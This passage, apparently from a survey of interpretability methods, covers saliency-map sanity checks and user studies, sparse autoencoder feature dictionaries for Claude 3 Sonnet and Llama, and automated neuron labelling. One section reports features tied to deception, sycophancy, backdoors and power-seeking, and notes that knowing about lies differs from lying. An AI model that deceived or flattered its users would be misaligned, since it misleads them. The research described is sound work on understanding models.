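The usual threshold is 0.04. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), the unit takes the name of the highest-scoring concept above that threshold.

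This threshold is low. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the labelled horses also cover 100, and the two share 8, the score is 8/192, or about 0.042. The unit then qualifies as a horse detector even though 92% of its area lies outside any horse. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the original paper gives no reason for choosing 0.04 and that even its best examples reach an overlap of only about 30%. The original paper states that its qualitative results don't depend on the threshold, though the number of units that get a name does.

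The more basic limit is the vocabulary, because a unit can't score well if it detects something nobody has labelled. A unit for source tags might get no name, or be named after whatever usually lies at the bottom of photographs. Neuron 4e:55 could be named a cat detector or a car detector, depending on which overlap was larger, but it could be named a V detector only if someone had outlined V shapes. The score also doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for its answers, which would take an ablation to test.

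### Maps that survive the loss of what the model learned

A heat map may look convincing just because it traces the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change when the weights do. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its map by Grad-CAM's to get finer detail.

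In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still produced plausible maps that covered most of a handwritten digit. The researchers found that such maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

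Some methods gave results that a person could easily misread. Integrated gradients multiplies a form of gradient by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird from the photograph remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomized many layers. But when they kept track of which pixels counted for and against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues had tested Guided Grad-CAM with people in their own study. Viewers saw a map for one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which object it was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM is apparently easier to read, even though it fails the randomization test.

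Passing that test isn't enough either, because a map can depend on the trained model and still reveal little about why the model preferred one answer to another. *READ* (2026), which introduces a saliency method for video models, found that randomizing the weights substantially changed the maps from every method it tested. But with Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, the maps for a model's first and second choice of class correlated at 0.70 to 0.77. The new method's maps correlated at less than 0.06, though that result comes from its developers.

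### Whether the maps help people

Colin and colleagues asked 1,150 people to learn to predict a classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without seeing any maps. In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second it separated two families of leaves, and in the third, two species of fox that it often confused. These are the percentages of correct predictions in the final round:

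| Task | No map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, gave a statistically significant benefit over the three rounds in the first two tasks. Grad-CAM did so only in the first task. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because the highlighted parts of the two species look too much alike. Across their tasks, maps helped less where the highlighted regions were more similar. Standard automatic measures of how faithful a map is to the model did not predict which maps would help.

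In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes, using 19 studies with a total of 950 participants. People who saw a single prediction of a bird's species with its Grad-CAM map believed 72% of the correct predictions, but also 67% of the wrong ones. In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to choose the right one. They did so 71% of the time when the model's own prediction was correct, but only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it was wrong.

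This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use heat maps to decide when to overrule a model. It also means studies should not rely on asking people how much they trust a map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification, but a high rating might only mean that the map was persuasive.

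The horse classifier posed a different problem, because nobody knew beforehand that there was a shortcut to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated this situation by planting misleading cues in training data and confirming that the models relied on them. They tested heat maps and two other types of explanation, and all three were ineffective when the user didn't know what the cue was, especially for cues like a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in models that had none. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure how well explanations perform on this problem and concluded that some may detect unknown cues.

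The source tag was an easy case, so its discovery conflicts less with these results than it seems to. The tag was a visible object, separate from the horse, that appeared in roughly the same corner each time. A blurred background covers most of the picture, so a heat map would at best show that the background mattered. The horse classifier is also a success that researchers chose to publish, so we can't tell from it how often people look at such maps and miss the shortcut, as happened with the padding around the aeroplanes.

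*Feature salience* (2026) finds that heat maps tend to follow whatever stands out visually, even when something else is more informative for the task. Brain lesions often stand out in a scan, so a heat map might highlight a lesion whether or not the model had used it. The paper therefore recommends re-evaluating published successes. The source tag finding would hold up in such a review because the researchers removed the tag and saw the classifier's answer change.

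### Questions that a heat map can answer

Heat maps do better when the evidence for a label is in a definite place. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomization tests depend on the task. Its experiments use images with more than one object, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and train one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. An observer then knows where the evidence must be. The maps, even those from Guided Backpropagation, highlighted the object that decided the label and looked different from those of a random network.

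This reply is good but limited. The husky experiment supports it, because participants mainly had to find out whether the model was using the animal or the background. The reply doesn't help with the foxes, where the model uses the same parts of both animals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews the field and similarly recommends these methods for triage, debugging and initial audits, but not as a complete explanation of what a model computes.

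Recent work has tried to make the questions more precise. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which object in a photograph a heat map was for, a question whose answer the researchers could check. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that users may want to know different things. One might ask why the model answered "sports car", another why it preferred that to some other class, and a third why it recognized a car at all. An accurate map made for one of these questions can mislead someone who reads it as the answer to another.

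*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists what a researcher has to specify before a heat map has a definite meaning, including the output, the units that receive a score (such as pixels or larger regions) and the baseline. The baseline is the input that represents the absence of evidence, and it can affect whether a shortcut shows up on the map. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With an all-black baseline, the letters of a pure black watermark therefore score zero, however much the model relies on them. An all-white baseline would reveal those letters but hide white ones, and a researcher who doesn't yet suspect a watermark has no particular reason to try both.

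## The feature dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet

A heat map can show where the evidence for an answer is, but a person still has to work out what the model recognized there. Researchers build feature dictionaries to help identify what it recognized. A feature dictionary is a long list of directions used to break down a model's activations at each token into the few directions that are active. In May 2024, Anthropic described three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time. The largest had more than 33 million entries, all initially unnamed.

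### How a sparse autoencoder learns its list

The list comes from a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train on another model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes an activation for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is a constant and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the features:

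x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, and b is a constant vector. The encoder weights determine when a feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature contributes when active.

With more features than neurons, there are many ways to rebuild the same x. Training looks for weights that minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total activation of the features. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid most of the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions.

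Suppose a model has only two neurons, one for red things and one for square things, and an autoencoder has learned three features with λ = 0.1 and no constant in the decoder.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Encoder constant | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1.4, 1.4) | −2.8 | (0.7, 0.7) |

A red circle gives the activations (2, 0). Feature 1 gets an activation of 2, the others get zero, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. A red square gives (2, 2). Features 1 and 2 get zero and feature 3 gets 2.8 + 2.8 − 2.8 = 2.8, so the decoder returns (1.96, 1.96). The error is 0.003 and the penalty is about 0.28. An autoencoder that used features 1 and 2 for the red square, each with an activation of 2, would rebuild it exactly but have a penalty of 0.4. If red squares are common, training therefore favours a separate feature for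 them, although "red" and "square" would describe them just as well.

The penalty also makes activations a little too small, because it grows with their size. A common alternative is the top-k rule, which keeps the k largest feature activations on each input and sets the others to zero. Someone has to choose k, and a bad choice can leave many features unrecovered. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

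*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why the team gave up on training a language model without superposition. In a simplified example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because the second loss is lower, training makes the neuron polysemantic even without superposition.

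### What a feature's page shows

Training leaves each feature with a number, some encoder weights and a direction. A person opens the feature's display page to find out what it might mean. Bricken and colleagues published such pages for a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, after training autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. A page shows texts that activate the feature at various strengths, and the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. It also has a machine-written label, and sometimes a shorter one written by a person.

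Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looked up the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator describes growing grim about the mouth. Four features contributed noticeably. People had labelled them as "grow" or "grown", word endings with "-ing", words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" (with a question mark), and physical verbs related to the body. The machine label for the last feature was about physical actions involving force or effort, which hardly fits "growing" here. Its top examples were phrases like "her nostrils flared", so Grindrod concluded that the feature responds to verbs used with body parts. The machine label was misleading, but a reader could correct it using the examples on the same page.

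One of the paper's contributors rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The rubric covered how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that became more likely. The rater scored 412 intervals of activation from 162 features and neurons. The samples covered the whole range, so that a clear theme among the strongest activations couldn't hide incoherence among weaker ones. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

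The difference is large, but it comes from a single rater on the research team and a very small model. It doesn't show that neurons in general are uninterpretable, and Cammarata's later audits of larger models suggest that they aren't.

### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2023 it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. They trained three dictionaries, and many of the features were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million tokens.

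| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Remaining, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Feature 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary seems to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations are on mentions of the bridge, while its weaker ones include mentions of similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. It is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text.

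The researchers wanted evidence that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the output accordingly. To test the first claim, they had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies it). They checked a number of the ratings by hand. The strong activations all fitted the label well. The test couldn't show how many mentions of the bridge the feature misses, because the feature was active in every rated text.

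For the second claim, they amplified the feature. Claude then talked only about the bridge and, Grindrod recounts, even identified itself as the bridge. He points out that such steering usually needs a higher activation than the feature would normally reach and often reduces the output to nonsense.

Templeton and colleagues chose this feature and three others because they had straightforward meanings, and they didn't present them as typical of the dictionary.

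### Features for lies and flattery

The researchers also looked for features that might matter for safety. Nobody could read millions of entries, so they mainly wrote prompts about a topic and looked at the most active features. This method finds only features related to topics someone thinks to look for. Many of the most active features had to do with punctuation or particular words, so the researchers kept those that were active on several prompts about the topic and inactive on contrasting ones.

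*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features related to software backdoors, bias, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, among others. In a blog post of the same name, Willison picks out three related to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear: one for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind, one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise.

Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding from such a list that the model flatters or deceives people, distinguishing between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". A model that can follow a novel about a courtier probably needs some representation of flattery. To show that the model is flattering a user, a researcher would have to find the feature active in the model's own replies and show that those replies depend on it.

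Successful steering doesn't fully settle this either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which a direction has two parts: one that tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, and one that can change the output but is normally dormant. When a researcher edits the activations along the combined direction, the concept's signal passes through the dormant part and changes the output by a route the model had not been using.

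A simpler mistake is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. In the case of Claude 3 Sonnet, that could discard 35% of the variance before anyone had changed a single feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that avoids this:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation vector, z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit, and D contains the decoder directions. The part of h that the dictionary does not reconstruct stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

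### What decides which features are on the list

The number of features for San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet depends on the size of the dictionary. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, recount that Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one, the middle dictionary had two and the largest had eleven, each more specific. This is called feature splitting. No dictionary size is obviously the right one. Someone who wants to monitor every mention of San Francisco would prefer one feature, while someone studying how the model gives directions might need all eleven.

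Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts into single features, as the autoencoder in the red square example did. With enough features, the sparsity penalty can favour "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and so on over separate features for colours and shapes. Grindrod reports work by Leask and colleagues suggesting that small dictionaries lack useful features while large ones contain composites of other features. If so, no dictionary size gives a uniquely correct list of features.

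A related problem, feature absorption, can stop a general feature from activating on some inputs it should cover. Suppose one feature stands for women's names and another for the name "Lily". When "Lily" appears, activating one feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating both. The general feature may then come to mean "women's names other than Lily", and a person who reads its top examples probably won't notice the exception. Absorption also makes an inactive feature poor evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce the problem by training nested groups of features, with the smallest group under the most pressure to be general.

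A concept that rarely appears in the training text may never get a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that specialized sampling of that text improves access to rare concepts. Training also starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. A feature that appears in both dictionaries is less likely to be an accident of one run, but its label could still be wrong.

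Even very large dictionaries have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. They thought a complete set of features would be orders of magnitude larger. Ronge and colleagues object that nobody has said precisely what "complete" would mean. The objection is fair, since the number of concepts depends on how finely one divides them.

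These problems bear on whether features are units of meaning at all. Grindrod defends holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. On the rival view, a model builds the meaning of "king" from features such as "royal" and "masculine". He replies that being able to rebuild an activation from features doesn't make them parts of its meaning. If you printed every English word and cut each sheet into ten strips, you could rebuild many words from shared strips, but no strip would mean anything. He adds that real features are often far too specific to be basic meanings, so he would place them alongside words in the same network of relations. A defender of feature dictionaries can accept most of this, because a feature doesn't have to be an atom of meaning to be useful. It only has to respond to something a person can describe and affect the output predictably.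 The strips of paper do neither, and Grindrod grants that readable features are suggestive. Still, if holism is right, it is risky to label a feature without looking at its neighbours.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using a public dictionary of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Another language model had labeled the features. Their first tests succeeded. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee, and more active the closer a sentence was to the topic. The unmodified model completed "My favorite drink is" with cocktails, but when the feature was amplified, it completed the sentence with coffee.

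Other features matched their labels less well. One in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Given the start of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the unmodified model wrote "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model used words like "casket" instead. A "Morocco" feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals". A feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

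They also tested whether labels distinguish neighbouring features. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, so they wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label. The matching feature was the most active one for only two of the five lists. On the list for "references to coffee and its cultural significance", three other features were more active than the one with that label. Someone who wanted to steer the model towards that subject would have had trouble choosing a feature by its label.

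This may count only against the features' labels, not the features themselves. The "coff" feature was quite consistent, since it responded to a piece of spelling and suppressing it removed words with that spelling. A model that writes text token by token needs some features like this, and one would expect to find them near the output, as layer 29 is. Anthropic took its dictionaries from the middle of the model, and Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best there. They acknowledge that their examples are not a representative sample.

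Their criticism is more convincing as a warning about how people use dictionaries. Anyone searching 32,000 features for "coffee" must rely on the labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if the only evidence is selected examples. They rate it higher if it predicts activations on new text, and highest if it also withstands counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. A person had to think of "coffin", which is a good counterexample.

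### Readable features from a model that has learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a more basic weakness of good label scores, using the kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heat maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then looked at texts with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the feature was active on those tokens.

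In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. This can happen because even a network with random weights turns the word "coffee" into much the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can learn a "coffee" feature from an untrained model. In a control where each occurrence of a word entered the model as fresh random numbers, the scores fell to nearly chance.

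Much of the evidence against this objection comes from the same study. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. The scores also distinguished trained from random models better at the smallest sizes, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between the two in their one-layer model. A feature for a single word might therefore reflect only the input. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is much harder to explain this way because it is active on both text and pictures, and a random network would not be expected to represent the two alike.

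Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every dictionary with one from a random language model and measuring how abstract its features are. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two checks address different sources of apparent interpretability. If an autoencoder with random parts produces features that look as readable as a trained one's, some of the readability must come from how people select and describe examples rather than from what the autoencoder learned.

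### The most active features and the hardest images

An average score can also hide problems with the features that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 autoencoders and ranked their features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total feature activation on an input. A judge model then read a feature's description and ordered three texts from lowest to highest activation. It was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing.

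The most dominant features were slightly harder to describe, although ideally they would be the clearest. The difference was only 2.3 percentage points, and it wasn't statistically significant for two of the seven types of autoencoder, Gated and JumpReLU. Zhang and Wang suggest this may be only because the settings for those two allowed more features to be active at once.

Dominant features were also more redundant. Several could have nearly the same decoder direction while being active in different contexts, which the researchers call feature sharding. In one autoencoder, one feature was active mostly on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely in most of the prompts tested. Having two features might suit someone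 studying grammar, but someone who ablated only the first to remove their shared effect would leave the second in place.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variance. But when a language model described a feature and then predicted its activations on other images, the average correlation with the true values was between 0.02 and 0.43. Most of the standard measures of interpretability didn't agree with one another, so a researcher could make a dictionary look better or worse by choosing which measure to report.

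The features may not be the only cause of these low correlations. The language model was given another model's captions of 16 patches per image instead of the images themselves, and a caption can easily leave out the texture or shape that matters. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their scores compare well with some earlier results for text. They also ran a small survey in which people did the same task. The model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, but with only 14 usable images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

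### What dictionaries are for now

The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still widely used. Researchers no longer have to train their own dictionaries. They can download public sets such as Llama Scope and Gemma Scope and browse the features on the website Neuronpedia. Anthropic has since turned to transcoders, a related kind of network that imitates what a layer does, to trace how features influence one another.

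Other researchers use dictionaries for practical tasks, with mixed results. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one project that removes features for language identity from a search system, so that a query can find documents in other languages. Another uses the opposite intervention to make a model answer in a chosen language. In its comparison of two methods, a direction computed straight from the model's activations scored 84.5, and one from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The methods used different layers, which may explain part of the difference, but the task clearly didn't require an autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders also looked less useful for classifying text once researchers compared them with stronger methods that use the activations directly.

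The survey explains many of the apparent disagreements by separating claims that people tend to confuse. A feature might predict whether a review is positive, allow someone to make the model's writing more positive, or be what the model uses to judge the review. Evidence for one of these claims isn't enough to establish the others. For the first two, a researcher already knows what to look for and can often collect labelled examples, so a simpler method is available. A dictionary is more useful when nobody has a list of concepts yet, because a person can run a text through the model and see which features are active.

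## GPT-4's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, and the labelling systems that followed

A feature dictionary with millions of entries is hard to use without labels, and people can't read examples for that many entries. OpenAI tried using a language model for labelling in May 2023, a year before Anthropic described its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and then test the labels.

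### How GPT-4 wrote and tested a label

For each neuron, GPT-4 read some texts with the neuron's activation beside each token, and wrote a short label. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the model in this role the explainer. In the next step, called simulation, GPT-4 received the label and a text without activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. Finally, a program compared the predictions with the real activations by computing their Pearson correlation:

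r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the real activation at a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds to days and months, but its label is "days of the week". The text has five tokens.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
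|---|---|---|
| On | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 6 | 10 |
| or | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 |
| June | 4 | 0 |

Both columns average 2. The differences from the average are (−2, 4, −2, −2, 2) and (−2, 8, −2, −2, −2). Multiplying them token by token and adding gives 4 + 32 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 40. Their squares add up to 32 and 80, so the score is 40/√(32 × 80), or about 0.79. With the label "days and months" and a prediction of 10 for both words, the score would be 0.97.

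The first label doesn't cover June and still scores almost 0.8. The size of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a prediction of 5 for Friday would have given the same result. In the real test, the program pooled the tokens from several texts, including some that activated the neuron most strongly and others chosen at random.

### About one good label in 300

OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. (The 1.7% figure that Cammarata compared with his own audit came from a more generous measure.) Most of the neurons with good labels weren't very interesting, and the researchers found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had labelled poorly. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those contractors wrote for comparison.

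Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its label and revised the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Labels from more capable models also scored higher, so at least some of the low scores came from bad labels rather than from neurons that were impossible to describe.

The scores also don't measure what a neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the description "full stops" would score well in both cases.

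Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their first test checked whether a neuron was active on all texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. Their second checked whether the model uses the neuron to carry that concept, in which case changing the neuron should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Even for the labels GPT-4 was most confident about, error rates were high and changing the neurons had little or none of the expected effect. The failure on the second test is harder to excuse, because the first sets a strict standard for a phrase that summarizes a few texts. Still, someone who sees only the label would take it to meet that standard.

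### Cheaper scores for millions of features

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute for a large dictionary. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. Their explainer, the open model Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label. A million labels cost about $200.

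In detection, a scoring model takes the label and several excerpts and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, the pipeline marks some tokens in each excerpt, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. One of the pipeline's sample prompts has a label about positions in American football and an excerpt about the coaches of an offensive line, with "about" and "men" marked. The right answer in fuzzing is no because neither word is a position, even though the excerpt is about football.

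These are the estimated costs of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

| Score | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The faster form of simulation needs probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't release, so many researchers would have to use the slower form. Even detection costs almost 30 times as much as writing the labels, which gives people a reason to publish labels without testing them.

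Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted excerpts of text, then compared these ratings with the automated scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the two methods that take less compute than simulation agreed with people about as well or better. The labels had also improved relative to those written by people. Labels from Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's, though they described sparse autoencoder features, whereas OpenAI's described neurons.

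A single label can score very differently on different tests. One feature's label, which began "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The model could pass the fuzzing test by recognizing that the marked text was part of a link, but simulation required it to predict which parts of the link would activate the feature, and the label didn't specify them. Another label, for verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because nearly any sentence contains such a verb.

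Someone therefore has to decide what a label will be used for before choosing how to score it. The URL label may be adequate for finding documents that contain a certain kind of link, but it would be a poor guide for working out how the model processes a web address.

### Which examples the explainer reads

The label also depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on the strongest activations with labels based on the whole range. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range produced a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. The broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing, and the narrower one scored 0.80.

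For another feature, however, the strongest examples produced the better label. It described food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57, not much better than guessing. Sampling from the whole range gave better scores on average, but a person looking up a feature can't tell from its label whether that method helped or hurt.

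If the test also used only the strongest activations, the narrow label for the first feature would look accurate, because the test would leave out the cases the label misses. OpenAI's test relied heavily on the texts with the strongest activations, and many later tests did the same.

### Labels for what a feature does

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them, and no selection of input texts will help much in describing these. Shone and Dunlap found one such neuron, which adds "John" in two unrelated contexts. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model write words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple description.

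For such features, the explainer can read how the output changes when someone amplifies the feature. Intervention scoring then tests the resulting label by generating text with and without amplifying the feature, and measuring the probability a scoring model assigns to the label after each text. The score is the average difference in log probability. If the label "words about reputation" had a probability of 0.02 after the amplified text and 0.005 after the ordinary text, that pair would contribute ln(0.02/0.005), or about 1.4.

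Amplifying a feature so much that the model repeats one word is an easy way to get a high score, so researchers have to compare features at the same strength, measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's predictions for the next token. With this control, features from a trained autoencoder scored clearly better than random ones. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look unreadable from their inputs probably have the wrong kind of label.

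Paulo and colleagues also describe a method by Kharlapenko and colleagues that uses no example texts. It prompts the model for the meaning of a placeholder word and inserts the feature into the model's activations at that word, so the model's answer should be about the feature. This may take less compute, and nobody has to choose examples. But the answer is still only a proposed label and needs the same tests as any other.

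### Two labels for unit 0

The website Neuronpedia illustrates the problem of untested labels. Its page for unit 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small shows two different labels, neither of which has a score. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5, using the same labelling method, wrote that the unit responds to mentions of a particular NBA player and to sequences of repeated numerals or patterns like ASCII art.

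Both labels may be partly right, since a basketball player's name is a personal name. But only the older label predicts a response to "Paris", and only the newer one to a row of sevens. A person with access to the model could test both predictions in a minute, but nobody will do this by hand for every unit, so researchers have built agents that do it automatically.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe such a system. For each proposed label, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the model and scores the label on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing. It then checks where the label did worst, proposes revisions and repeats the test. If two labels with different meanings score about equally well, the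 agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

One feature in a Gemma 2 model was first labelled as relating to knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After revision, the best labels all mentioned informal French, which turned out to be what mainly activated the feature. The original label described the subject of the texts but not their language.

The overall results are less convincing. A revised label beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was compared with up to four revised labels. If the ranking of all five were random, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. The true chance rate is probably lower, because the revised labels for a feature are often nearly identical, but the comparison still can't show how much the revisions helped. The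 agent also revised its labels to do well on the same measures that decided the winner. A fairer test would compare one final label with the original, using new prompts written by someone else.

### The same sentence in Serbian

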